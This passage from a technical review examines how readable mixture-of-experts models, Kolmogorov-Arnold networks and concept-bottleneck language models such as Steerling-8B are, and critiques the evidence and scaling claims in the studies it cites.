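The researchers checked whether the MoEs were just benefiting from more weights by comparing OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights and uses 1 billion per token, with OLMo-7B, a dense model of the same family. OLMoE scored higher, although OLMo-7B uses seven times as many weights on each token. Among the MoEs, those with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8 experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3, which runs 8 of 128.

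### Does the test favour MoEs?

Herbst and colleagues tested every layer of each dense model but every expert in every layer of each MoE, and kept the best result for each concept. They therefore had 32 results to choose from per concept for OLMo-7B and 1,024 for OLMoE. They had 256 for Mixtral and 6,144 for Qwen3, so the apparent effect of sparser routing could partly come from having more results to choose from.

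Having more candidates to choose from raises the best score most when each is tested on few tokens, and the researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. If Qwen3's router divided 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert would get about 310, with about 78 of those in the held-out quarter. Suppose 100 experts each have a neuron that is right 90% of the time. If each were tested on 78 tokens, the highest score would typically be about 97%, while the highest among 32 equally good dense layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would be about 92%. Luck would inflate the results in this way if the same held-out tokens were also used to choose the best expert.

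Filtering can also change the mix of examples. The researchers balanced their samples before filtering them, so the tokens that reached a particular expert could be unbalanced. If 90% of them are nouns, a classifier that always predicts "noun" has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample.

Testing an expert's neurons only on the tokens routed to it is reasonable, because they do nothing on other tokens. A neuron that would respond to both closing brackets and French verbs is effectively a bracket neuron if no French verbs ever reach it. But the router has done some of the separating, so anyone interpreting the neuron has to understand the router too. The main comparison doesn't control for this. A fair control would divide a dense model's neurons into equally many groups, test each group on its own cluster of tokens and keep the best.

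The chess experiments by Yang and colleagues avoid the filtering problem. They counted an expert's neurons as zero on tokens the expert didn't process, and compared models that trained on the same games and used the same number of weights per token. On a measure of how well single neurons matched facts about the board, an ordinary MoE scored 0.42 and a dense model scored 0.36, but the MoE had four times as many neurons to choose from. Sparse routing probably makes neurons cleaner, but nobody has measured by how much under equal conditions.

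### What do experts specialise in?

Even if single neurons stay hard to read, a person who knew what each expert was for could learn a lot from a routing log. Developers disagree about what experts specialise in. According to Herbst and colleagues, the DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE papers reported that experts specialise in broad domains such as biology or code, while the Mixtral and OpenMoE papers found that routing mostly follows individual tokens and syntax.

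The two camps partly measured different things. According to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), Mixtral's developers compared how tokens from different domains spread across the experts, whereas DeepSeekMoE's developers measured how much worse the model performed without its top experts. The same expert can also fit both descriptions. If an expert handles only brackets, which make up 10% of the tokens in code and 1% in novels, it will be used ten times as often on code, so a count by domain will make it look like a code expert.

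Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) that some of the findings reflect how particular models were made. Mixtral's experts show little specialisation, probably because they began as copies of a single dense network. OpenMoE seemed to route a token the same way whatever its context, which they attribute to too little training. They also tested a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, on the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text. It used mostly the same experts for both in its first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers.

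Herbst and colleagues propose that experts specialise in narrow tasks. They took the 40 passages in which each expert changed the residual stream most and gave 20 of them to a language model, which wrote a one-sentence label. They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three MoEs. The labels included these:

| Expert | What it seems to do |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical and biological terms |
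| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Continues patents and legal documents |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes brackets in LaTeX |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Continues phrases after "and" or "or" |
| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Names provinces, counties and districts in Iran |

A language model tested each label by using it to tell 10 more of the expert's 40 passages from 10 passages in which other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. But the 40 passages were the expert's strongest cases from a sample of 2 million tokens, of which an OLMoE expert would process about 250,000. As with the SoLU neurons, a label that fits the strongest cases may not fit the rest. Some labels failed even on the strongest cases. One described "achievement and overcoming verbs", but its expert also responded to ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

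The researchers also wrote new prompts to test 30 of the labels in OLMoE. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the matching expert should be active on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped the expert being tested 80% of the time. These results are weaker than they look because OLMoE runs only 8 of 64 experts. The router would skip a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time, and an active expert can usually make the top eight by raising the word's probability slightly. The cases in which the expert was the largest contributor are better evidence.

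### Evidence against specialisation

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that an expert's role depends on how the model arranges its residual stream. Because the router is a single matrix, tokens with similar streams must get similar scores:

‖R x₁ − R x₂‖ ≤ ‖R‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

‖R‖ is the most that R can stretch any vector. The converse doesn't hold, because tokens with very different streams can also go to the same experts. Understanding the experts is therefore at least as hard as understanding the stream, which is also an unsolved problem in dense models.

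Researchers gave three MoEs solutions by many language models to 30 competition mathematics problems, and listed the experts used most for each solution. The lists overlapped by about 60% when two models had solved the same problem, and by about the same amount when one model had solved two different problems. Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote the solution as on which problem it solved.

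The last layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts for a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon while the model processed them as prompts. The routing diverged only once the model began generating text. Pruning 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on generated text. Someone who tested only on prompts would wrongly conclude that those experts hardly mattered.

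Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that the router gives much of its weight to the same few experts whatever the subject. They sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and examined three MoEs. In the layers they highlight, between two and five experts received 30% to 71% of the router's total weight across all the subjects. These experts mostly handled grammar and question words, while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts.

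Suppressing these busy experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced its correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. The researchers didn't suppress other experts for comparison, so they can't tell how much of the drop was specific to this group. They also recorded routing mainly at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way, which may explain some of the overlap between subjects.

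### MoE-X and Monet

Some designers have changed the MoE itself to make it more legible. Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X so that fewer neurons are active inside each expert. Its neurons output exactly zero when the sum of their inputs is negative, whereas the usual function turns most negative sums into small nonzero values. In their chess model, this reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

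MoE-X also routes each token to the experts that should activate the fewest neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights. If the sums in an expert with D neurons have mean μ and standard deviation σ on a given token, and follow a normal distribution, the expected number of active neurons is

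D · Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1.5 predicts about 137 active neurons and a ratio of −0.5 predicts about 632, so the router would prefer the first expert. In tests, the router's scores closely tracked the experts' actual sparsity.

Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead uses very many tiny experts. Each expert corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each of two shorter lists, so two lists of 300 would index 90,000 experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that this pairing makes the experts less independent. An expert's score combines the scores of its two entries, so if experts (1,1) and (2,2) both score highly, at least one of (1,2) and (2,1) must too, whether or not it is useful.

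They trained all these designs on chess, with the same number of active weights:

| Model | Loss | How well single neurons match board facts | How well neurons reconstruct the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.210 and 0.212 | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X clearly beat the ordinary MoE only at reconstructing the board, and nearly all of that gain came from changing the neurons. The new neurons with ordinary routing already scored 0.829. Monet did worse than the dense model on both measures, but this test scored neurons, and Monet's designers meant people to interpret whole experts. The wide dense model mentioned earlier had the highest single-neuron score, 0.53, so width can help at least as much as routing if the designer accepts the extra compute.

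On ordinary text, MoE-X performed about as well as a standard MoE. On one collection of web pages, its loss was about 0.06 nats higher than the standard MoE's with a small model and 0.04 nats lower with a larger one. Across four collections and two model sizes, MoE-X did better in three of eight comparisons. Both kinds of MoE predicted text better than GPT-2 models trained on the same data, but they used about 50% more weights per token.

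### Experts that work as a group

In May 2026, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released EMO, an MoE whose experts form groups by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min designed it around the observation that tokens in a document usually share a subject, so no one has to label the documents. During training, the router averages its scores for each expert over a whole document, selects the d experts with the highest averages and picks each token's 8 experts from this pool.

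The size of the pool varies randomly between documents, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose. With a fixed size, the model worked poorly when users kept a different number of experts. The designers also had to change the load-balancing penalty. Developers usually calculate it over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts. EMO calculates it over a much larger batch, so the documents together use all the experts while each one keeps to its own pool.

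With all its experts, EMO did slightly worse than a standard MoE of the same size trained on the same trillion tokens. It scored 63.1% to the standard model's 63.9% on the nine multiple-choice tests, and 57.9% to 59.7% on five tests of written answers. It was slightly ahead on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects (42.8% to 42.4%), but behind on MMLU-Pro, a harder version (18.5% to 19.3%), and on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems (12.0% to 13.9%).

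The researchers then chose the most relevant experts for each subject and deleted the rest, without any further training:

| Experts kept | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 32 (25%) | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 (12.5%) | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 (6.25%) | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

The standard MoE lost about 10 percentage points with 32 experts and 15 points with 16. On MMLU, a loss of 15 points would leave it barely above the 25% expected from guessing. EMO lost 2.9 points with 16 experts, about a sixth of its lead over guessing. A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to choose a good set of experts.

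The groups correspond to recognisable subjects. When the researchers clustered tokens by their routing, EMO's clusters included health, news reporting and US politics, while the standard MoE's included prepositions and definite articles. Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the announcement of the model, gives the example of a health article. Nearly all of the article's tokens fall in EMO's health cluster, but the standard MoE's largest cluster for the article consists of words such as "the" and "your". EMO's small groups did poorly on a category of miscellaneous questions, which is further evidence that they hold knowledge of particular subjects.

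### Separable modules are not always readable

EMO's experts are separable, meaning a group of them works without the others. As with GRAM's modules, this lets a person say where the model handles health questions, but not how it answers them. In a standard MoE, by contrast, a person may be able to describe what one expert does, such as closing LaTeX brackets, but can't run the experts for one subject on their own.

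Giving experts named roles doesn't solve the problem either. In *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as film posters and plot summaries. One expert had to use only the poster, another only the plot, and others the information that the two share or that emerges from combining them. The experts could still learn overlapping representations, and explanations of which inputs mattered then became less faithful. Penalising the overlap made them more faithful with little loss of accuracy.

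An engineer or an AI can still remove a separable module or retrain it on its own. In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min further trained a group of 32 EMO experts apart from the rest of the model, then put them back. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the 32 experts by themselves.

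## What do Kolmogorov–Arnold networks make readable, and where do they fall behind?

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) can be read in much finer detail than a mixture of experts, because it replaces the weight on each connection with a curve that a person can plot. When a quantity depends on a few variables through a fairly simple formula, people can use a small KAN to find the formula. On images and text, KANs are usually slower than ordinary networks and no more accurate, and a KAN language model has far too many curves for anyone to read.

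### The theorem

In the 1950s the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region. For n inputs between 0 and 1,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σⱼ Φⱼ( Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ) )

where i runs from 1 to n and j from 1 to 2n + 1. Each inner curve φⱼᵢ takes a single input, and each outer curve Φⱼ takes a single sum. A function of two inputs therefore needs at most ten inner curves and five outer ones.

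The theorem guarantees that the curves exist, but they can be jagged or even fractal, so a network may be unable to learn them. For decades most researchers thought this made the theorem useless for machine learning. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio subtitled a 1989 paper "Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant".

### From the theorem to a network

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, kept the curves and sums but dropped the fixed two-layer shape. In their networks, every connection has its own learned curve, and every node just adds up what it receives:

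yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

A single layer with one output is a generalized additive model. Stacking layers lets the network express joint effects of several inputs, because each curve in the second layer acts on a sum of first-layer curves. Extra layers can also make the curves smoother. For example, exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) has a smooth three-layer form but may not have a smooth two-layer one. The researchers expected most functions in science to be smooth and built from simpler parts, so that the theorem's worst cases would rarely matter.

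Each curve is mainly a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The network stores the spline as a weighted sum of small bumps, each covering a few neighbouring intervals, and gradient descent adjusts their heights. A cubic spline with five intervals has eight bumps. To make a trained KAN more precise, a user can divide the curves into finer intervals, fit the new splines to the old ones and continue training. If the target function has a smooth representation that fits the network's shape, doubling the number of intervals can cut the error by a factor of 16, however many inputs there are.

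### Multiplication with six curves

A KAN has no direct way to multiply two inputs, but it can use the identity

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

This takes two hidden nodes, A and B, and six curves:

| Connection | Curve | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| x to A | x | Straight line |
| y to A | y | Straight line |
| x to B | x² | Parabola |
| y to B | y² | Parabola |
| A to output | ½A² | Parabola |
| B to output | −½B | Straight line |

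For x = 3 and y = 4, A is 7 and B is 25, so the output is 24.5 − 12.5 = 12. Liu and colleagues trained a larger KAN to multiply and then pruned it, and the remaining network computed products this way.

A reader who sees all six curves still has to know the identity to recognise multiplication. The curves also aren't unique, because the identity from the bilinear layers, ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², would work too but give different plots. KAN 2.0, a later version that *SW-KAN* (2026) describes, makes products easier to read by adding nodes that multiply.

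### From curves to a formula

Liu and colleagues demonstrated how to extract a formula with data from f(x, y) = exp(sin(πx) + y²). They started with five hidden nodes, and so 15 curves, and trained the network to minimise

prediction loss + λ(M + S)

M is the sum of the curves' average sizes. S is an entropy, which is high when many curves have similar sizes and low when a few are much larger than the rest. It is ln 4, or about 1.39, for four equally large curves, and zero if only one curve is nonzero. The penalty therefore pushes the network to use few curves.

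Next, the software pruned the hidden nodes, keeping only those with at least one incoming curve and one outgoing curve whose average sizes were above 0.01. One node remained, leaving three curves that looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.

The user then matches each curve to a known function g by fitting

c · g(ax + b) + d

The software can suggest candidates for g. Once every curve has a match, further training adjusts only a, b, c and d. In the example, the loss fell to the limit of the computer's numerical precision, and the resulting formula was correct, with π rounded to 3.14. If a curve matches nothing in the software's library, the user still has its plot.

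### The original claims

The 2024 paper presented KANs as promising alternatives to ordinary networks, at least for small scientific problems. In one test, a KAN with about 100 parameters (learned numbers) solved a differential equation with a hundredth of the squared error of an ordinary network with about 10,000. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison might be unfair to the ordinary network because the true solution was a formula. On a collection of equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, the two kinds of network performed about equally. KANs took about ten times as long to train as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters.

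The best-known example comes from knot theory, where the task was to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that helps tell knots apart, from 17 other measurements. A KAN with about 200 parameters was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 78% for an earlier DeepMind network with about 300,000. But a group at Georgia Tech soon reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters, so the large gap in size is weak evidence that KANs need fewer parameters than ordinary networks.

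The researchers also tried to recover a formula for the signature. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had already found one that uses three of the measurements:

λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

The mathematicians' formula predicts a knot's signature with 83.1% accuracy. The KAN's automatic formula scored 84.0%, but it was a long nest of exponentials, sines, tangents and arctangents. When the researchers assumed the formula was a ratio of polynomials, they got a short one that resembled the mathematicians' and scored 82.8%. Much of the readability therefore came from the researchers' guess about the formula's form. A broader search for relations between knot measurements found three that mathematicians already knew and no new ones.

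### Comparisons at equal size

Counting nodes makes a KAN look smaller than it is. By the formulas in Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, a connection with a five-interval cubic spline has 11 parameters and takes 262 arithmetic operations. A connection in an ordinary network has one parameter and takes two operations. For a fairer test, Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of network at equal numbers of parameters, and again at equal amounts of arithmetic. With equal parameters, the results were:

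| Type of task | Datasets | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | Ordinary networks on six, KANs on one, one near tie |
| Images | 8 | Ordinary networks on all |
| Audio | 2 | Ordinary networks on both |
| Text | 2 | Ordinary networks on one; KANs seemed ahead on the other |
| Fitting formulas | 8 | KANs on seven |

When the networks being compared used the same number of arithmetic operations, KANs also lost their apparent lead on text and most of their lead on formulas. They did better on two formulas, worse on one and roughly the same on the rest.

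Yu and colleagues then gave ordinary networks spline activation functions, and these networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. The KANs' advantage therefore came from their flexible curves and didn't require a separate curve on every connection. That is bad news for anyone who wants legible weights, because the separate curves are what make a KAN's connections readable. All the networks were small, however, with at most five hidden layers.

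The same comparison tested another early claim, that KANs can learn something new without forgetting what they learned before. Liu and colleagues had shown a KAN five peaks along a line, one after another, and it retained them all. They attributed this to the fact that moving one bump of a spline changes the curve only nearby. Yu and colleagues taught networks to recognise handwritten digits, one group at a time, in three groups. By the end, the KANs got every digit in the first two groups wrong, while the ordinary networks still got roughly 50% to 75% of them right.

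A likely reason is that each peak on the line had its own stretch of the curve, whereas images of different digits share the same pixels and range of brightness. An edit to a KAN is confined to a range of values, not to a subject, so changing a small stretch of one curve can affect every digit.

### Speed and larger inputs

*Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Dahal, Murad and Rahimi, 2025) tests image classifiers with learned curves in their filters. On handwritten digits, the KAN version was about as accurate as the ordinary one (98.8% against 98.9%) but needed nearly eight times as much arithmetic. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the KAN identified 42.8% correctly, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet, an ordinary network from 2012. The KAN took four times as long per image as AlexNet, even though it had 65% as many parameters.

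The ImageNet comparison isn't fully matched, because the researchers downloaded a pretrained AlexNet but trained the KAN themselves, which took 48 days on old graphics processors. They also found that finer curves hardly helped. On the digits, going from four intervals to eight raised accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points but required 77% more arithmetic, and going from eight to 16 lowered accuracy.

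KANs are slow partly because graphics processors work best when they apply one function to a large batch of numbers, and a KAN has a different function on every connection. Training can also become unstable because so many curves change at once, according to *DualFlexKAN* (Ortiz, Gallego-Molina and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a design that lets connections share curves or use fixed functions, and reports better accuracy than standard KANs with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. Sharing leaves fewer curves to read, but each one affects more of the computation.

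### Small networks for science

KANs remain useful in physics, where a network can be small enough to draw. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) uses a KAN with four inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which gives it 25 curves. The paper's drawing of the network shows the less important curves as dashed lines. *SW-KAN* also describes work in which KAN layers solved equations for the mechanics of solids more accurately than ordinary layers, and with less training.

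Even a tiny KAN can be misleading, though. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained one with seven curves on sin(x + y²), which needs only three: a straight line, a parabola and a sine. The network fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled any of those three, so a reader with an accurate plot of every curve would still not have found the formula.

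They then gave each curve a switch and added a training penalty for every curve left on. The first layer now showed x and y², but the sine was still spread over two layers because the network was deeper than the problem required. They fixed this by making the depth learnable too. On ten standard test formulas, switches alone made the networks smaller but less accurate, while learning the depth as well generally made them smaller and more accurate.

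The method also worked on some real data. It cut a KAN that predicted the strength of concrete from 351 curves to 64, with a slightly lower error. But for a chaotic model of three species in a food chain, the smaller networks were less accurate, sometimes by a lot. The results also depended on the random starting point and on how heavily the researchers penalised extra curves.

### KAN layers in transformers

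Liu and colleagues suggested building "kansformers", transformers with KANs in place of their blocks of ordinary neurons. Alves and Vicente (2026) tested several versions in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*. Some had a separate function on every connection, while others kept ordinary dense weights and shared a few learned functions across groups of units. The second design had already worked well in image transformers.

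The models had about 14 million parameters and were trained on 10 million words of mostly child-directed and transcribed speech. The KAN versions with shared curves did about as well as two ordinary designs, with losses of 3.78 and 3.80 nats compared with 3.77 and 3.82. All four picked the grammatical sentence from a pair about 63% of the time. The KAN versions with a separate curve on every connection had losses about 0.25 nats higher and picked the grammatical sentence about 59% of the time.

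Sharing curves didn't make the models fast either. On a graphics card, a layer with shared polynomial curves took 5.5 times as long as an ordinary layer, although it did less than 1% more arithmetic. Most of the extra time was spent evaluating the curves, which had no optimised software. At 286 million parameters, the better of two shared-curve models predicted text less accurately than an ordinary model after the same number of training steps, needing 0.890 bits per byte compared with 0.846. It also processed text at less than 60% of the ordinary model's speed. Alves and Vicente ran each of these larger models only once, so they don't rule out KANs catching up with better software or longer training.

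Nobody has yet shown convincingly that KANs work at the scale of large language models, as Barez and colleagues noted in November 2026. *Singularity Formation* (2026), which restates the case for KANs, leaves large-scale use to future work.

### Why readable curves don't add up to a readable model

Alves and Vicente also examined every curve in a six-layer language model trained on 60,000 short conversations in the voice of a fish. Each layer connected 384 inputs to 384 outputs, so the six layers had 884,736 curves in total. Spending one minute on each would take a person more than seven years of full-time work.

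A KAN's curves show its computation more faithfully than similar plots show an ordinary network's. Each curve is an exact part of the computation, so deleting it removes only that term from a sum. A plot for an ordinary network can be made by varying one input and holding the others fixed, but it describes the network only when the other inputs have those values.

Pruning doesn't remove enough curves to make the model readable. Removing the least active 20% to 25% had almost no effect on the loss, but the same was true of pruning an ordinary network by about as much. Removing half raised the loss from 0.288 to 0.355 nats and still left more than 440,000 curves. Training the model to be sparse from the start might work better, as it did for the small scientific networks.

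Individual curves were also simple only when the splines were coarse. The researchers took the 50 most active curves in each layer and tried to fit them with six standard types of function:

| Intervals per curve | Curves with a close fit | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.371 |

With two intervals, every curve is a mixture of the same six shapes, so none can become very complicated. Even in an untrained network, about 63% of the most active curves had a close fit. Training made the curves simpler, but much of their simplicity came from the coarse splines.

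Finding a formula for every curve wouldn't make the model much easier to understand. Most of the close fits were cubic polynomials, which have four coefficients each, so describing all 884,736 curves this way would take about 3.5 million numbers. A reader would still have to work out what the curves do together. Each output of a layer adds up 384 curves, so tracing one output back through two such layers involves 147,840 curves, even without counting attention.

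KAN curves are also harder to interpret in a transformer, because their inputs may have no single meaning. The horizontal axis of a first-layer curve in a physics KAN might be an energy or a length. In a transformer, it is an entry of the residual stream, and KANs don't prevent superposition there, so the same entries can still represent French, code and chess. A reader could then know the exact shape of the curve from entry 17 to entry 200 without knowing whether it helps the model recognise French or chess.

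## Can a large language model be built around named concepts without losing performance?

A KAN's curves are exact, but in a language model nobody knows what their inputs mean. Designers of concept-based models instead choose concepts that people can name and make the network's output depend on them. Guide Labs, an AI company, scaled this approach up to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. It performs reasonably well for the compute used to train it. But it also has an unlabelled route that bypasses its concepts, and a smaller model trained without that route did much worse.

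### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck for classifiers in 2020. In a bird classifier, for example, the first part of the network might score wing colour and beak shape, and the second part would name the species from those scores alone. Training needs labels for both the concepts and the answers, and penalises mistakes in either. In the original version, the answer is a weighted sum of the scores, so a person can see how much each concept contributed.

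A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. If the two parts of the model train together, the first can learn to encode extra information in small differences between scores. For example, a "sports" score might be 0.81 for articles about women and 0.79 for articles about men, and the second part could learn to use that difference. Researchers call this concept leakage. Koh and colleagues countered it by training the second part on the correct concept labels instead of the first part's predictions.

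In 2025, Sun and colleagues applied the idea to language models with CB-LLM ("concept bottleneck large language model"). They used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular datasets. For a collection of news articles, the concepts included world, sport, business and technology. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such lists as far too narrow for a model that has to handle web pages, code and mathematics.

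Even a long list of named concepts leaves some information out. In 2024, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, who later co-founded Guide Labs, and colleagues therefore gave generative models a side channel for unlabelled information. They penalised overlap between this channel and the named concepts to keep it from duplicating them. Steerling uses the same basic arrangement.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

To train Steerling, Guide Labs first needed concept labels for its training text. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone and a few dozen cover demographic references and AI safety. A smaller model then labelled the full training text, about 11 billion passages.

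To check whether the concepts meant anything to people, the researchers showed nine participants lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label. The participants recognised a clear concept in 55% of responses and saw mostly noise in 17%. A second group rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for people's names.

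The labels on individual passages are noisier. A language model rated how well they fitted new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### How each score splits into contributions

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in each block in any order. For every position, its 32 transformer layers produce a final hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model computes a score for each possible token directly from h. Steerling first rewrites h as a sum:

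h = Σᵢ aᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼUⱼ + ε

Kᵢ is a learned pattern for named concept i, and aᵢ is its activation, between 0 and 1. Uⱼ and bⱼ are the corresponding patterns and activations for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learns for itself. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts are active at each position.

To score token y, the model multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry in the token's list of weights, W_y, and adds the results. It can do this separately for every term in the sum, so the score splits exactly:

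score of y = Σᵢ aᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ bⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the weights for the token "goal" are (1, 0.5). The score is then 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. With one named and one unlabelled concept, it might split like this:

| Part | Activation × pattern | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.8 × (1, 1) = (0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 |
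| Residual | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 3.5 |

Switching off "football" and leaving the rest alone lowers the score to exactly 1.7.

The split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because the residual makes up any difference between the concept parts and the original h. With the residual included, the model's predictions are the same as if the concept layer weren't there. A sparse autoencoder attached to an ordinary model gives an equally exact split if its error counts as one of the parts.

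Steerling differs from a sparse autoencoder mainly in its training. Training randomly removes some of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so the model can't rely on it too heavily. Penalties also push the unlabelled concepts to account for what the named ones miss, without duplicating them.

Another penalty makes the named concepts match their labels. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which token, so training combines the activations aₜ at the passage's masked tokens:

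P(concept in passage) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − aₜ)

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training also starts by replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones, much as Koh and colleagues did, then gradually shifts to the model's own predictions.

### What it means that concepts carry 88% of the score

Madsen and colleagues measure what share of a token's score comes from concepts. They add the absolute contributions of the named concepts and the unlabelled concepts, each taken as a group, and divide by that sum plus the absolute contribution of the residual. In the "goal" example the share is 3.0/3.5, or 86%. Steerling averaged 87.6% after its main training and 89.3% after further training to follow instructions.

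The 88% includes the unlabelled concepts, so it is not the share that a person can read. The researchers don't report the named concepts' share separately. The measure can also understate the residual's influence when large contributions cancel. If the named concepts add 10, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 95%, but the residual accounts for half of the final score of 2.

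There is better evidence that the named concepts track their labels. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports that it detects the concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning that a passage with a given concept scores higher than one without it about 96% of the time.

### Is the cost a small, fixed offset?

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) first claimed, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, that concepts impose only a modest, constant penalty, which they called a "fixed tax". They trained models of three sizes with and without a concept layer, and found that the two kinds improved at nearly the same rate as compute increased.

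Madsen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with four families of models. Two were ordinary models, one predicting the next token and the other using diffusion, and the other two added a concept layer to these. The researchers trained each family at four levels of compute. At each level, they tried four to six model sizes, fitted a curve to the losses and took its lowest point as the best achievable loss. They then fitted power laws across the four levels:

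best loss ∝ C^α, best model size ∝ C^β

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. A third fit estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The brackets give 90% intervals:

| Family | Loss exponent α | Size exponent β | Remaining loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
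| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The paper gives two values for the last size exponent, one in an appendix's text and the other in the table beside it. Losses can be compared within each pair but not between next-token and diffusion models, because the diffusion losses are estimates of an upper bound.

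With ten times the compute, the loss falls by 13% for ordinary next-token models and by 15% for models with concepts. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer shifts the exponents by "a small, fixed offset", but a fixed shift in an exponent makes the gap in loss change with compute. Taken literally, the fits imply that models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

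The researchers caution that the steeper slope exaggerates how much models with concepts improve with size. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept layer holds about 89% of the weights in the smallest models and 4% in Steerling. This makes the smallest models with concepts do unusually badly. The estimates of the remaining loss are also too uncertain to show which kind of model would eventually perform better.

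The two models in each pair also had different compute budgets. In units of 10¹⁸ operations, the ordinary models had budgets of 6, 10, 30 and 100, while the models with concepts had 10, 30, 110 and 309. Only two budgets, 10 and 30, appear in both sets. The budgets span a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude.

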